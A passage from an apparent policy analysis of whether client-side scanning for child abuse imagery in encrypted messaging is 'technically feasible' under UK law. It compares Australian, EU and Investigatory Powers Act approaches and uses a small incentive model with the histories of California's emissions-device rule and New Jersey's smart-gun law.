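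*Towards a Framework for Evaluating CSAM Prevention & Detection Tools*, by Peersman, May-Chahal and colleagues, sets out nine criteria, including security, fairness and effect on human rights. The evaluators read project descriptions and regular progress reports and held review sessions with the developers. They had no access to the code and couldn't run tests, according to the computer scientist Eerke Boiten in *A well-executed exercise in snake oil evaluation* (2023), a post on the blog Bentham's Gaze. In their January 2023 report, the evaluators could therefore say which safeguards a design included, but not how often a tool found abuse or flagged innocent pictures.

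Four of the five projects appeared to use client-side scanning. The fifth promised to detect nudity and age "within" end-to-end encryption, which Boiten called provably impossible. None could claim to find new abuse images reliably. Without real examples, some projects used substitutes such as adult material, or nudity combined with an estimate of age from the face, which doesn't work if the picture shows no face. The developers generally had no plans for handling false positives or appeals, and most saw it as a selling point that their tools could be used on other kinds of content.

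Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer, wrote in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Bugs still considered harmful* that none of the prototypes came close to meeting reasonable requirements for efficacy and privacy. Anderson co-wrote *Bugs in our Pockets* and saw the results as support for its argument. The support is fairly weak, because a few months' work on £85,000 is little guide to what Apple or Meta could build. But the evaluation undercuts any claim that the fund had proved scanning could be both effective and private, since nobody independent had measured either.

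### The security researchers and GCHQ

*Bugs in our Pockets* found no design that would substantially help the police without unduly endangering law-abiding people. Its fourteen authors include Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two of the founders of modern cryptography. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson replied that they had found "no reason why client side scanning techniques cannot be implemented safely" in many situations. Levy was then technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre, and Robinson was technical director for cryptanalysis at its parent agency, GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence service. They said they were not stating government policy.

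The two papers disagree partly because they focus on different crimes. Levy and Robinson divide online child abuse into seven patterns, including offenders sharing images, adults grooming children, and people forwarding abuse images in disgust or as a bad joke. They concede that offenders who share images with each other would probably use modified apps that don't report accurately. A child being groomed is very unlikely to do that, so a scanner on the child's phone could work even if a determined offender could easily disable one. This is a good defence of tools that warn children, but it does little to justify scanning every adult's pictures.

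On planted images, Levy and Robinson agree that it is fairly easy to make a harmless picture that triggers a scanner. They rely on several independent checks before anyone tells the police. These checks should prevent most wrongful investigations, but they require more people to look at the picture.

The hardest disagreement is about who controls the list. Software that compares fingerprints works the same way whether they come from abuse images or political cartoons, and users can't tell which they are. Abelson and colleagues fear that governments will add new targets, that spies or criminals will corrupt the organisations that compile the list, and that abusive partners will misuse the scanner. Levy and Robinson propose a common list from child-protection groups around the world, with cryptographic guarantees and private audits. That would make secret additions much harder. But the cryptography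 can show only that a phone holds the approved list, so people would still have to trust those who had seen the images. It also can't stop a parliament from approving a second list. Levy and Robinson accept that the legal and policy problems are probably harder than the technical ones, but think they can be solved.

There is some evidence that lists of scanning targets grow. Abelson and colleagues predicted in 2021 that once phones could scan, courts might order them to block intimate images shared without consent. In May, Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) announced that its codes would recommend hash matching for such images on certain services. The UK government's *Draft amendments to illegal content codes of practice for user-to-user services* limit the measure to publicly shared images and apply it only "where technically feasible". Abelson and colleagues were right about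 the next target, but the extension was made publicly, after a consultation, and does not cover private messages. Extending section 121 to private intimate images would need new legislation.

Levy and Robinson also note that in 2021 the American clearing house for reporting abuse received 29.4 million reports and passed 102,842 to the National Crime Agency, which referred 20,038 to local police. In the same year the police arrested or interviewed more than 6,500 people over child abuse offences, and the authorities safeguarded more than 8,700 children. Levy and Robinson couldn't say how many of those cases began with a company's report, so the figures don't show how many children scanning protects. But losing a large share of 20,000 police leads a year would be serious.

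The child-protection case rests on privacy as well as arrests, because every new copy of an abuse image violates the privacy of the child in it. The IWF asked Ofcom to keep giving weight to that when balancing the rights involved, and to read "technically feasible" broadly enough to cover innovative measures as well as those the industry already uses widely. The National Crime Agency concentrated on engineering in its comments to Ofcom. It wanted tools that could handle very large demand and adapt as offenders changed their methods.

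### A missing technology or conflicting goals?

Suppose engineers built a scanner that never flagged an innocent picture or missed a listed one, that nobody could disable, and that ran on the cheapest phone. Suppose also that independent auditors had checked every image behind its list. Many of the objections would disappear. Poor accuracy, slow phones and stolen lists are engineering problems that may be solved in time. Evasion is partly an engineering problem too, although offenders will keep adapting and the work of stopping them may never end.

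But if this perfect scanner reports a match, someone other than Bob still learns what Alice sent. No future invention can keep the content between Alice and Bob and also reveal it to the police.

The perfect scanner could also be switched to a different list later. Engineers can make such a change visible and require several organisations to approve it, but they can't guarantee that those organisations will refuse it.

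Blocking without reporting avoids most of the conflict over secrecy, because outsiders learn nothing about the picture if the result stays on the phone. This is the best candidate for scanning that keeps messages confidential, but it gives up the investigations that many supporters want and makes the phone enforce rules its owner didn't choose. *When PETs misbehave* (2023) analyses client-side scanning through contextual integrity, the theory that privacy depends on whether information flows as people expect in a given setting. Scanning on the device can violate what people expect of a private conversation, even though it at first seems to improve both privacy and security.

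The Internet Society's *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (2024) rejects client-side scanning as "incompatible with a safe overall finding of technical feasibility". That conclusion depends largely on what counts as safe. A security engineer can estimate how much risk a scanner adds, but engineering can't determine whether protecting children justifies that risk. The ministers' promise to wait for feasibility can therefore settle only part of the dispute over reporting scanners.

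### What human rights law adds

The closest judgment is the European Court of Human Rights' *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). In 2017 Russia's security service ordered the messaging company Telegram to hand over information for decrypting the messages of six users suspected of terrorism-related activities. Telegram refused, saying that the six had used end-to-end encryption and that it couldn't comply without creating a backdoor that would weaken the encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, an ordinary Telegram user, and 34 others challenged the order in the Russian courts and lost.

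The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Russia had violated the right to respect for private life and correspondence. It held that the duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate because it risked forcing companies to weaken encryption for all users, including people who posed no threat. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, called the judgment "highly relevant" for every state in the European Convention on Human Rights. These include the UK, whose courts must take the judgment into account but aren't strictly bound by it.

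Opponents can fairly argue that client-side scanning, like decryption, affects everyone in order to catch a few. But the case was about decryption, and the Russian law was much harsher than section 121. It required companies to store the contents of all messages for six months and gave the security services direct access to them without adequate safeguards. Russia also offered no evidence against the claim that decryption would affect all users, and the court accepted that claim cautiously, using words such as "apparently" and "allegedly". The UK would certainly contest the equivalent claim about scanning. The court also said that privacy isn't absolute and noted calls for ways to investigate crime without weakening encryption.

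Human rights law can also require a state to protect children in ways that limit privacy. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), which *Podchasov* cites, the same court ruled against Finland because its law gave the police no way to identify who had posted a sexual advertisement in a 12-year-old boy's name. A Technology Notice that required blocking listed images on the phone, with no report to anyone, would therefore be easier to defend than one that required sending human reviewers content a classifier had flagged as possibly illegal.

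## How have other laws on encrypted services dealt with feasibility?

Australia requires messaging companies to look for known abuse images unless this is infeasible or would weaken encryption, and a company that relies on either exception must take other action instead. The European Union has been debating since 2022 whether to require scanning, and so far has only permitted it. The UK's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires ministers to consider feasibility before they order a company to make data readable, but doesn't make feasibility a condition of the order.

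### Australia: a duty with exceptions

The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, rejected two codes the industry had drafted and wrote binding standards instead. eSafety's *Online Safety (Relevant Electronic Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) covers messaging, dating and gaming services, among others, and took effect that December. Section 19 requires messaging services to detect and remove known child sexual abuse material, meaning images that an expert body has verified and recorded in a shared database. Unlike a Technology Notice, this duty applies to every such service without an order from the regulator.

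Under section 19(3), a company need not use a technology if doing so is not "technically feasible or reasonably practicable". It also need not use a technology that would build a "systemic weakness" into the service, give an end-to-end encrypted service a new ability to decrypt, or "render methods of encryption used in the service less effective".

eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025) reads "technically feasible" very literally. If current technology makes something possible, it is feasible "no matter the resources required". Cost and proportionality belong to the test of what is reasonably practicable, so a start-up with few users and little risk could be excused from hash matching that it was perfectly able to build. An earlier draft had counted cost towards technical feasibility itself, and companies would have had to "demonstrate" that detection was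 infeasible, according to iTnews' *eSafety lays out industry standards enforcing online message and file scans*.

The final standard therefore has separate tests for whether a scanner can be built, whether it is worth the burden and whether it would weaken encryption. British ministers relied on the phrase "technically feasible" to cover all three. The Australian wording is clearer, but it doesn't mention client-side scanning. A regulator could argue that a scanner which checks a photograph before encryption leaves the "methods of encryption" just as effective. The company would reply that a scanner on every phone is a systemic weakness. The guidance says that companies don't have to "undermine end-to-end encryption", which supports the company's argument, but it also requires a weakness to be real and not merely theoretical.

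### What an excused company still owes

An encrypted messenger with three million users in Australia would be unable to match images on its server, and would not have to give itself a key to decrypt them. It would still have to take "appropriate alternative action". eSafety suggests matching hashes on the parts of the service that aren't encrypted, such as profile pictures, and looking for suspicious behaviour, such as an account that keeps joining and leaving groups. It also suggests letting users forward recent messages when they report someone, and blurring possible abuse material, which on an encrypted service would require some analysis on the phone.

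The messaging service must also run systems and processes that "effectively deter" and "effectively disrupt" the sharing of abuse material, including images that nobody has catalogued. This duty has no feasibility exception, though the company has to add technologies only where appropriate.

Finally, section 22 imposes a development duty on messaging services, dating services, games with messaging and other high-risk services that averaged at least 1,000,000 monthly active users in Australia over the previous calendar year. Each must run "a program of investment and development activities" for the year, including work designed to improve detection of child abuse and pro-terror material. The UK's development notices, by contrast, bind only a company that Ofcom has singled out.

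The Australian duty is broad but fairly loose. The spending must "effectively address the need", given the type of service and its number of users, but the standard sets no minimum budget, technical target or deadline for a working tool. A programme can include joining an industry body, sharing best practice and giving money to a child-protection charity. A messaging service could probably comply for years by improving detection on public profiles, without working on private messages.

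The company makes the first judgment about feasibility, but eSafety can require it to justify that judgment in a report. The report must also list the available technologies that the company did not use, in order to protect its encryption or avoid a systemic weakness, and describe what it did instead. eSafety can separately ask what a development programme cost and achieved. If eSafety disagrees with a company and seeks a penalty, the Federal Court decides.

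This reporting power is perhaps the best part of the design, because a company that claims an exception has to explain itself to someone who can investigate. But messaging companies have to submit these reports only when eSafety asks, and the standard doesn't require anyone to publish them. So outsiders can't easily tell how often companies say scanning is infeasible, or whether their reasons are good.

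### What Australia has found so far

Most of the published findings come from a different power, which lets eSafety question companies about government expectations that are not themselves enforceable. eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 3*, which covers the second half of 2025, found that Apple used no proactive tools to detect sexual extortion on iMessage. Apple relied on its nudity warnings, which are on by default only for users it knows to be under 18. Meta's language-analysis tools on Messenger covered only public chats and messages that users had reported.

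A feasibility exception for encrypted messages explains only part of this, because companies also leave detection undone where they can read the messages. Microsoft used no proactive detection of sexual extortion on Teams, which is not end-to-end encrypted by default, though it was the only company in the report that used tools to detect live abuse in video calls. Discord had dropped a trial of language analysis because, it said, the tool was not accurate enough. eSafety has complained of "serious gaps" in companies' use of existing technology, such as language analysis.

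There is some evidence that the standards have changed what companies do. In a January 2026 briefing in eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026), officials credited their compliance work with new or better reporting tools at Google and WhatsApp. The benefits may be small, though. eSafety described Google's form as long and complicated, and Google received no user reports of child sexual exploitation on Google Messages from anywhere in the world during the six months. (The tool was new, so this is an early result.)

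A grace period ended in June 2025, but by November 2026 no entry in eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* cited the duty to detect known child abuse images or the duty to run a development programme. eSafety did formally warn OmeTV, a random video-chat app, over safety features that should have kept adults from contacting children. Roblox, a gaming platform, gave undertakings about similar protections.

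In the most important case so far, the regulator sued Telegram in July 2026, alleging that it had failed to detect and remove pro-terror material. This was the Australian Government's first Federal Court action under these codes and standards. The maximum penalty is A$54.6 million, according to Reuters' *Australia begins legal action against Telegram over alleged pro-terror material* (2026). The case was still before the court in November, when a judge allowed some people to be identified only by pseudonyms (Carolino, 2026, *Federal Court grants pseudonym orders in eSafety case against Telegram*). The duty to detect known terrorist material has the same exceptions as the one for abuse images, so the court might interpret "technically feasible" for the first time. But according to Telecompaper's *Australia takes Telegram to court over terrorist content*, the allegations concern publicly posted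 material. Telegram can read such material, so the court is unlikely to rule on what an encrypted service must do.

### The European Union: from orders to permission

The European Commission's 2022 proposal for a child sexual abuse regulation was closer to the UK's model. Messaging companies would first have to assess and reduce the risk of abuse on their services. If a significant risk remained, a national authority could ask a court or an independent administrative body for a detection order. The order could require a company to search for known or new abuse images for up to two years, or for grooming for up to one year.

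The proposal did not exempt end-to-end encrypted services. It let each company choose its own technology and required a new EU centre to offer free detection software. Whoever issued the order would have had to consider whether sufficiently reliable technology was available and how the order would affect users' rights. A judge would therefore have weighed feasibility, as Ofcom does, but the company would still have had to make its chosen method work.

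Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each removed the part that worried encrypted services most. Parliament's position of November 2023 kept detection orders but limited them to people or groups under reasonable suspicion, and excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. The Council's position, agreed in November 2025, dropped compulsory detection and would permanently allow companies to scan voluntarily. It also asked the Commission to report later on whether compulsory detection was necessary and feasible.

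That last provision is an unusual deferral clause. Under the UK Act, Ofcom could find scanning feasible and order it without going back to Parliament. Under the Council's text, a favourable report would create no duties unless the Commission proposed a new law and both legislatures passed it. This protects companies much better against a regulator that changes its mind, and it does not require them to work on the technology in the meantime.

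EU privacy law protects the confidentiality of messages, so companies need legal permission to scan them voluntarily. A temporary 2021 law gave that permission, and legislators extended it to April 2026. It then apparently lapsed, since in July Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *EU einig bei „Chatkontrolle“* reported that the permission was "coming back". CNA's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026) and Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) report that the renewal lasts until 2028 while negotiations on permanent rules continue. The permission makes little difference to a messenger whose servers can't read the messages, because it removes only the legal obstacle to scanning.

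By June 2026, the Council wanted to let services scan all their users voluntarily, while Parliament wanted to make them scan suspects, Meister (2026) reported from leaked negotiating documents in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*. Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, reported in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* that talks on 29 September ended without a deal. More than four years after the Commission's proposal, no court had issued a detection order, because the law that would allow one had not been passed.

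### The Investigatory Powers Act: feasibility weighed in secret

The UK already had another way to reach encrypted data. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* governs surveillance by the police and intelligence agencies. Under section 253, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to remain able to help carry out warrants. This can include the ability to remove encryption that the company itself applied. The authorities still need a warrant or other authorisation to obtain anyone's data.

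Before giving a notice, the Home Secretary must consider its likely benefits, the number of users affected, the cost and "the technical feasibility of complying". The notice must also be necessary and proportionate, and a senior judge called a Judicial Commissioner must approve it. An order that nobody could obey would be hard to defend as proportionate. But the Home Secretary judges feasibility first, and the Act lists it as a factor to consider, alongside cost.

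A company that disagrees with the notice can ask the Home Secretary to review it. The Home Secretary must then consult a Judicial Commissioner and a Technical Advisory Board, which considers the technical requirements and the cost. During the review, the company need not comply with the disputed parts, but under a 2024 amendment it must not change its service in ways that would reduce its existing ability to help. The company also may not reveal that the notice exists without the Home Secretary's permission.

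A company that receives an interception warrant normally has to take only the steps that are reasonably practicable. Under section 43, if the company was under a capability notice, those steps include everything that would have been practicable had it obeyed the notice. So it can't avoid a warrant by saying that it lacks a capability it was ordered to build.

In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the UK had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to the encrypted iCloud data of customers anywhere in the world. The order concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to backups, photographs and other files. Two weeks later Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in the UK and said existing users there would eventually have to turn it off. Apple also said it had never built a backdoor and never would.

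iMessage remained end-to-end encrypted, but the change still affected messages. Without Advanced Data Protection, an iCloud backup can contain the key to a user's stored messages, and Apple can open the backup if the law requires it.

Apple challenged the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but in April 2025 the tribunal refused and confirmed the bare details, though not whether the press reports were accurate. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' protected data. In October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, limited to British users. Advanced Data Protection was still unavailable to new users in the UK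 then.

Technical feasibility offered Apple little protection, because Apple could comply by weakening its product. It already held the keys for customers who hadn't chosen the stronger setting. It couldn't decrypt the files of customers who had, or turn the setting off for them remotely. But it could change its software, or refuse to store their data until they turned the setting off themselves. The dispute was about whether a government should be able to require this, and how much it would reduce users' security.

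## Does waiting for feasibility discourage companies from building the technology?

Waiting for feasibility can discourage companies from building the technology, because a company can postpone the duty by not building it. Carmakers in California seem to have done roughly this in the early 1960s. But they had agreed to act together before the law existed, and the later court cases ended without a ruling on whether they had deliberately delayed anything. In the UK, there is no public evidence that a messaging company has held back a scanner to avoid an order. The best-known companies object to scanning itself and would probably not build a scanner for private messages under any timetable.

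### A small model

Suppose a messaging company could develop a good scanner for £10 million and would gain £20 million from it, perhaps from parents who want it on their children's accounts. With no law, the company would go ahead. Now suppose the law requires every messaging company to scan everyone's messages as soon as anyone shows that scanning works, and that complying would cost the company £100 million, mostly from losing users. If the company developed the scanner, it would trigger this duty.

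Doing nothing might not save it, because a competitor or a supplier could develop a scanner instead. Call the chance of that q. The company would then bear the duty anyway, and might also have to pay extra to catch up in a hurry. Write c for the cost of development, b for the private benefit, K for the cost of the duty and d for the catch-up cost. On average, the company ends up with:

- b − c − K if it develops the scanner
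- −q(K + d) if it does nothing

Developing the scanner is the better choice only if:

b + qd > c + (1 − q)K

With the figures above and no catch-up cost, the company would develop a scanner that is profitable in itself only if it were more than 90% sure that someone else would trigger the duty anyway (q > 0.9). A catch-up cost of £50 million would lower that threshold to 60%, because waiting would then be riskier.

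Most of the problem goes away if the law sets a long-stop date, a fixed date on which the duty applies regardless of what anyone has built. The company then pays K whether or not it develops the scanner, so K drops out and the company develops it if b + d > c. It would develop even a scanner with no commercial value if catching up later would cost more than developing it now.

But companies may expect legislators to postpone the date if nobody is ready. If r is the chance that the date holds when the company has done nothing, the condition becomes b + rd > c + (1 − r)K. This is the original inequality with r in place of q, so a deadline that nobody believes has the same effect as a deferral clause. With the original figures, a company that put the chance of postponement at one in five would wait.

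A prohibition until ready bans an activity until someone has shown that a named safeguard works. Suppose the law bans a messaging service worth V to the company until a scanner exists, and then allows the service with the scanner. If the service would still be worth offering after the company had paid K and d, the company develops the scanner when:

b + qd + (1 − q)(V − K) > c

If V is £150 million and the other figures stay the same, this is true for any value of q. Even if the scanner brought no benefit of its own, the company would develop it unless someone else was at least 80% likely to do so. The incentive is reversed, so the company is now keenest to develop the scanner when nobody else is likely to succeed. The drawback is that everyone goes without the service in the meantime, which would be a very serious loss in the case of encrypted messaging. The company would also have a reason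 to overstate how well its scanner worked, whereas a deferral clause gives it a reason to understate this.

The model leaves out a good deal. It treats developing the technology and triggering the duty as one event, but a company may develop it in secret. It treats q as fixed, although companies can lower it by agreeing among themselves to hold back. It also omits suppliers, who would sell the technology and never bear the duty, and the possibility that a company would welcome a duty that hurt its competitors more. It can represent a refusal on principle only as a very large K.

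### California's two-device rule

In 1953 Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, asked whether the county could require cars to have devices that reduced smog. The county's lawyer, Harold Kennedy, replied that such a requirement would be "arbitrary, capricious, and void" until a satisfactory device was on the market, according to Ate Up With Motor's *Before the Muskie Act*, a history of early emissions law. In 1960 California passed a law that created a state board to test devices against limits on the hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in exhaust. New cars would need a certified device only once a year had passed since the board had certified at least two, according to the California Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board's *Report to Governor Edmund G. Brown and the Legislature* (1961).

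According to Kennedy and Weekes's *Control of Automobile Emissions*, the state's Attorney General accepted that requiring two devices to trigger the duty should keep prices down, but thought the rule's main purpose was to encourage research. Some forty-four devices were then in development. Opponents of the rule replied that if the authorities had held back the Salk polio vaccine until a competing vaccine existed, polio would have crippled many more children. The legislature eventually let a single device trigger the duty if it was cheap and durable enough and its owner licensed it to other manufacturers.

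The carmakers had already agreed in 1955, through the Automobile Manufacturers Association, to share pollution-control patents royalty-free. In January 1958 the association's engineering committee reaffirmed the idea of "a single announcement and a uniform adoption date" for any device. The committee's minutes were a grand jury exhibit, and a memorandum apparently written by government lawyers quotes them. A congressman had the memorandum printed in the Congressional Record (1971).

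This arrangement reduced both b and q in the model. A carmaker that had to share its invention and announce it jointly would gain little from being first. And if no carmaker would adopt a device until the others were ready, only an outsider was likely to trigger the duty.

The memorandum presents one side's case and presumably quotes the most damaging documents. Some of them are very damaging. Charles Heinen, a Chrysler engineer, thought the company's cars could meet the limits without a special device. In 1961 he told Donald Diggs, a visitor from the chemical company Du Pont, that Chrysler was not seeking certification because the rest of the industry would "severely" chastise it if it did. Diggs wrote the following year that the carmakers' only incentive was "to just barely solve the problem at the minimum cost".

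### What happened when outsiders succeeded

By early 1964 the carmakers expected the board to certify devices from other companies. In March their association announced a target of meeting the exhaust limits on 1967 models. An internal Ford memorandum from June shows that the company was preparing to comply on 1966 models, but it recommended that the later date "remain our public posture". Ford was preparing for the duty without making it apply sooner, which the simple model doesn't allow for.

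On 17 June 1964 the board certified four devices, three catalytic converters and an afterburner, none of which came from a carmaker. Their certification meant that the duty would apply to 1966 models. In August, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors told the board that most of their 1966 cars would comply, and the board congratulated them on a "significant contribution to the health and well being" of Californians.

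The dates of the applications fit the model well. Board resolutions reprinted in General Motors et al.'s *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971), which the carmakers' lawyers compiled, show that all four outside groups applied for certification in 1961. Chrysler applied in 1963. Ford applied in September 1964 and General Motors in October, after the outsiders had triggered the duty.

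Part of this has a more innocent explanation. General Motors and Ford had described their systems at an engineering conference in 1962, so they weren't hiding them. Even the government acknowledges in its memorandum that the air pump in General Motors' system was not ready at the start of 1964, and that a crash programme produced one in five or six months. But if the pump could be produced that quickly, it is hard to believe that the company had been working at full speed before.

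It is harder to show that the two-device rule caused the delay. The carmakers' agreements were older than the rule, and the carmakers also seem to have moved slowly on a different device, a cheap valve that feeds unburned fuel from the crankcase back into the engine. They fitted it to 1961 models in California, and an American Motors document suggests that one reason for announcing this early was to "possibly slow down any regulatory action". A Ford engineer reported in January 1961 that he had found no reason why the valve couldn't go on every 1962 car. No two-device rule applied outside California, yet the carmakers waited until the 1963 models to fit the valve nationwide, and agreed to that only after a senator and the federal health secretary had threatened legislation.

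The carmakers would probably have been slow under most laws, but this rule made waiting legal and left the timing partly to them. One grand jury witness also pointed out that a common adoption date "works both ways", since it could hurry companies that weren't ready and hold back those that were.

The rule could discourage suppliers too. In 1966 Louis Fuller, who ran Los Angeles County's air pollution agency, told state legislators about a manufacturer that seemed reluctant to invest millions of dollars in a device for used cars. As he understood it, this was partly because the law required two approved devices. An inventor who succeeded alone had no guaranteed customers until a competitor also succeeded.

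The four outsiders also gained almost nothing from their success with new cars, even though they had forced the industry to act. The carmakers used their own systems, and Ate Up With Motor found that none of the four devices ever went on a new car. The legislature had decided against compulsory maintenance, and the board doubted that the devices would still meet the limits after a year without it. In September 1965 the board therefore restricted the outsiders' certificates. A supplier who knew this history might hesitate to try the same thing.

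### What the antitrust case established

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the association and the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents from other companies. According to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, the government also alleged that executives had lied when they called it "technologically impossible" to fit new exhaust controls to all 1966 models. The carmakers denied wrongdoing. Chrysler complained that the charges would discourage the joint work on pollution that the government said it wanted. The complaint was reasonable, since the government had encouraged the companies to cooperate.

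The two sides settled the case before trial in October 1969, after a grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without returning an indictment. They settled through a consent decree, an agreement that a court approves and can enforce. The decree barred the carmakers from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981). It contained no admission of liability. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970) records that the defendants would not have settled with one. Cities and states had wanted an admission because it would have helped them claim damages.

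Many of those cities and states then asked the courts to make the carmakers fit controls to cars they had already sold. Real (1973), in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, dismissed their claims because antitrust law exists to protect competition and could not provide that remedy. The judge assumed, for the sake of argument, that the carmakers had agreed to delay installing devices that were known or easy to produce. The plaintiffs had conceded that their case did not involve proving any specific delay in development or any conspiracy to exclude outside manufacturers.

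The joint arrangement is therefore well documented. Real described it as preventing any carmaker from announcing a device without the others' agreement, and thought that the companies' conduct "occasionally bordered" on trickery. The documents support the claim that the companies used the arrangement to delay clean-air technology, but it remains an allegation. Neither case dealt with whether the two-device rule made them slower than another law would have. Congress did not copy the rule, and instead set fixed deadlines in the Clean Air Act of 1970.

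### New Jersey's smart-gun law

New Jersey tried a similar rule in a 2002 law on "personalized" handguns, which only an authorised user can fire. Dealers in the state would have to stop selling almost every other kind of new handgun about three years after a personalized one went on sale anywhere in the United States. The law aimed to prevent accidents, suicides and thefts without demanding a product that didn't exist.

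A single shop in any state could therefore set off a ban on ordinary handguns in New Jersey. In 2014 the German company Armatix was trying to sell the iP1, a pistol that fired only when it was close to a matching watch. Gun owners reacted furiously to a California shop associated with the pistol, and the shop denied ever having sold one. Andy Raymond, a dealer in Maryland, announced that he would sell it, received death threats and quickly gave up the plan. Many of those who objected gave the New Jersey law as their reason.

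This mechanism differs from the one in California. The duty would not have bound the Maryland dealer, because it applied only in New Jersey. But the gun owners who opposed the duty were also his customers, and they could make triggering it very unpleasant for him. Such a deferral clause gives everyone who dislikes the duty a reason to put pressure on whoever is closest to making it apply.

Later that year New Jersey's acting attorney general decided that the iP1 would not have triggered the law, because someone else could fire it while the owner's watch was nearby. So the pressure on the dealers had been unnecessary, but they could not have known that when they had to decide.

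As in California, some of the hostility predated the law. In 2000 gun owners boycotted Smith & Wesson after it reached an agreement with the Clinton administration that included developing smart guns. The iP1 was also expensive and fired only small-calibre ammunition, so it might have sold badly anyway. The law probably made things worse, but no one can say by how much.

Loretta Weinberg, the state senator who had championed the law, came to think it was holding the technology back and offered to support its repeal if the National Rifle Association stopped obstructing smart guns. In 2019 the state replaced the law. A commission now decides which personalized handguns meet its standards. Once it has approved one, dealers must offer at least one approved model but may still sell ordinary guns.

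The new law still applies only once the technology exists, but the duty it imposes is smaller. In the model, if K falls from £100 million to £5 million, the company develops the technology even if nobody else ever would, because its profit of £10 million exceeds the whole cost of the duty. An American company, Biofire, began taking orders in 2023 for a pistol that recognises its owner's fingerprint or face. One would expect this if the old law had been an obstacle, but sensors had also improved a great deal by then.

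### Is anyone holding back a scanner in the UK?

The rule in the model is harsher than the UK's power, because developing a scanner does not automatically lead to a Technology Notice. Let t be the chance that Ofcom orders the company to scan if it has developed a scanner, and let q now be the chance that Ofcom does so if it hasn't. The condition becomes:

b + qd > c + (t − q)K

With the original figures and no catch-up cost, the company would be deterred if developing the scanner raised the chance of an order by more than ten percentage points.

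Waiting for feasibility might well discourage companies from building the technology. A working scanner that a company had built for its own service would be the best possible evidence that scanning is feasible there. A company that voluntarily uses an accredited tool also takes a risk, because Ofcom can issue a notice requiring it to use that tool more effectively. But a company can develop a scanner without submitting it for accreditation, and Ofcom would still have to find an order proportionate. A messaging company's lawyers could reasonably advise against building a prototype, but they could not be sure that it would lead to an order.

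There is no public evidence that anyone has acted on this incentive, but that doesn't mean much. The carmakers' internal documents came to light because a grand jury collected them, and nobody has published comparable documents from messaging companies.

The companies' statements and actions fit a refusal on principle better than an attempt to avoid the British duty. A company trying only to avoid that duty would have no reason to refuse scanning before the duty existed, or in countries without one. Signal and WhatsApp objected to scanning private messages in any country, and Apple dropped its own scanning plan before the Act became law. Refusing also serves the companies' commercial interests, since privacy is a large part of what they offer their users.

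A low b could explain the rest, such as the gaps in detection that Australia's regulator found even where companies can read the messages, because a company that gains little from detection won't develop much of it, whether or not the law has a deferral clause.

If the companies mean what they say, the timing of the duty hardly matters. Suppose scanning would cost a company £1 billion worldwide in lost trust. It would develop a scanner only if it were more than 99% sure that the duty was coming anyway. In practice it could also give up the UK market, as Signal and WhatsApp said they would. A fixed date would probably not make such a company build a scanner either, but it would show whether a company was bluffing.

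### Orders to develop

Development notices are the Act's main protection against companies deliberately delaying work on the technology. Under Ofcom's draft guidance, such a notice was more likely where no accredited tool existed, so a company can't count on avoiding a notice by making sure there is nothing to accredit.

But ordering a company to try does not make it want to succeed. Under a development notice, the company has to spend c whatever happens, so c no longer affects its choice. It still gains b and risks K if the work succeeds. With the original figures, it would prefer success only if it were more than 80% sure that the duty was coming anyway, compared with 90% without a notice, so most of its reluctance remains.

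A company that made only a token effort would not be using its "best endeavours", but Ofcom would have to prove it. Ofcom must review compliance before the notice's last deadline, so it can check whether the company hired the engineers, ran the trials and wrote the reports. Ofcom would find it much harder to tell whether a project failed because the problem was too difficult or because the company's best engineers were working on something else. Australia's compulsory development programmes have the same difficulty.

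Ofcom has said that companies need not share what they develop, according to A&O Shearman. This should make them more willing to build scanners, because a messaging company could sell or license its own. Californian carmakers had to share their inventions without royalties, so none could profit much from being first. Letting companies keep their technology also makes it less likely that one company's success will lead to orders against its competitors, who would otherwise have a motive to discourage its work.

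But the same rule can also weaken the incentive to develop the technology. If a competitor keeps its scanner to itself, a company that does nothing is less likely to face an order, so q is lower and waiting is safer. The effect on b is probably small for companies that don't want to be known for scanning, so the rule may slightly weaken their incentive overall. It probably strengthens the incentive for a company that sells safety software as well as running a service.

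### Outside suppliers

Independent suppliers have no reason to wait because of K, since the messaging companies would bear it and a duty to scan would bring the suppliers customers. If enough suppliers work on the technology, q rises and a messaging company gains little by holding back, as carmakers found in 1964. The UK's rule is also better for suppliers than California's was, because Ofcom needs only one accredited tool before it can consider ordering a company to use it.

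The consultancy PUBLIC estimated in Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025) that 40 to 80 applicants would seek accreditation in each application period. This is some evidence that the Act hasn't stopped companies from developing scanning tools. But the estimate is only a forecast, drawing on 24 interviews, seven survey responses and published documents. It covers tools for terrorism content as well as child abuse, and tools for ordinary services as well as encrypted ones. All the applicants could be companies that scan public posts on servers, so the estimate doesn't show whether anyone is working on tools for encrypted messages.

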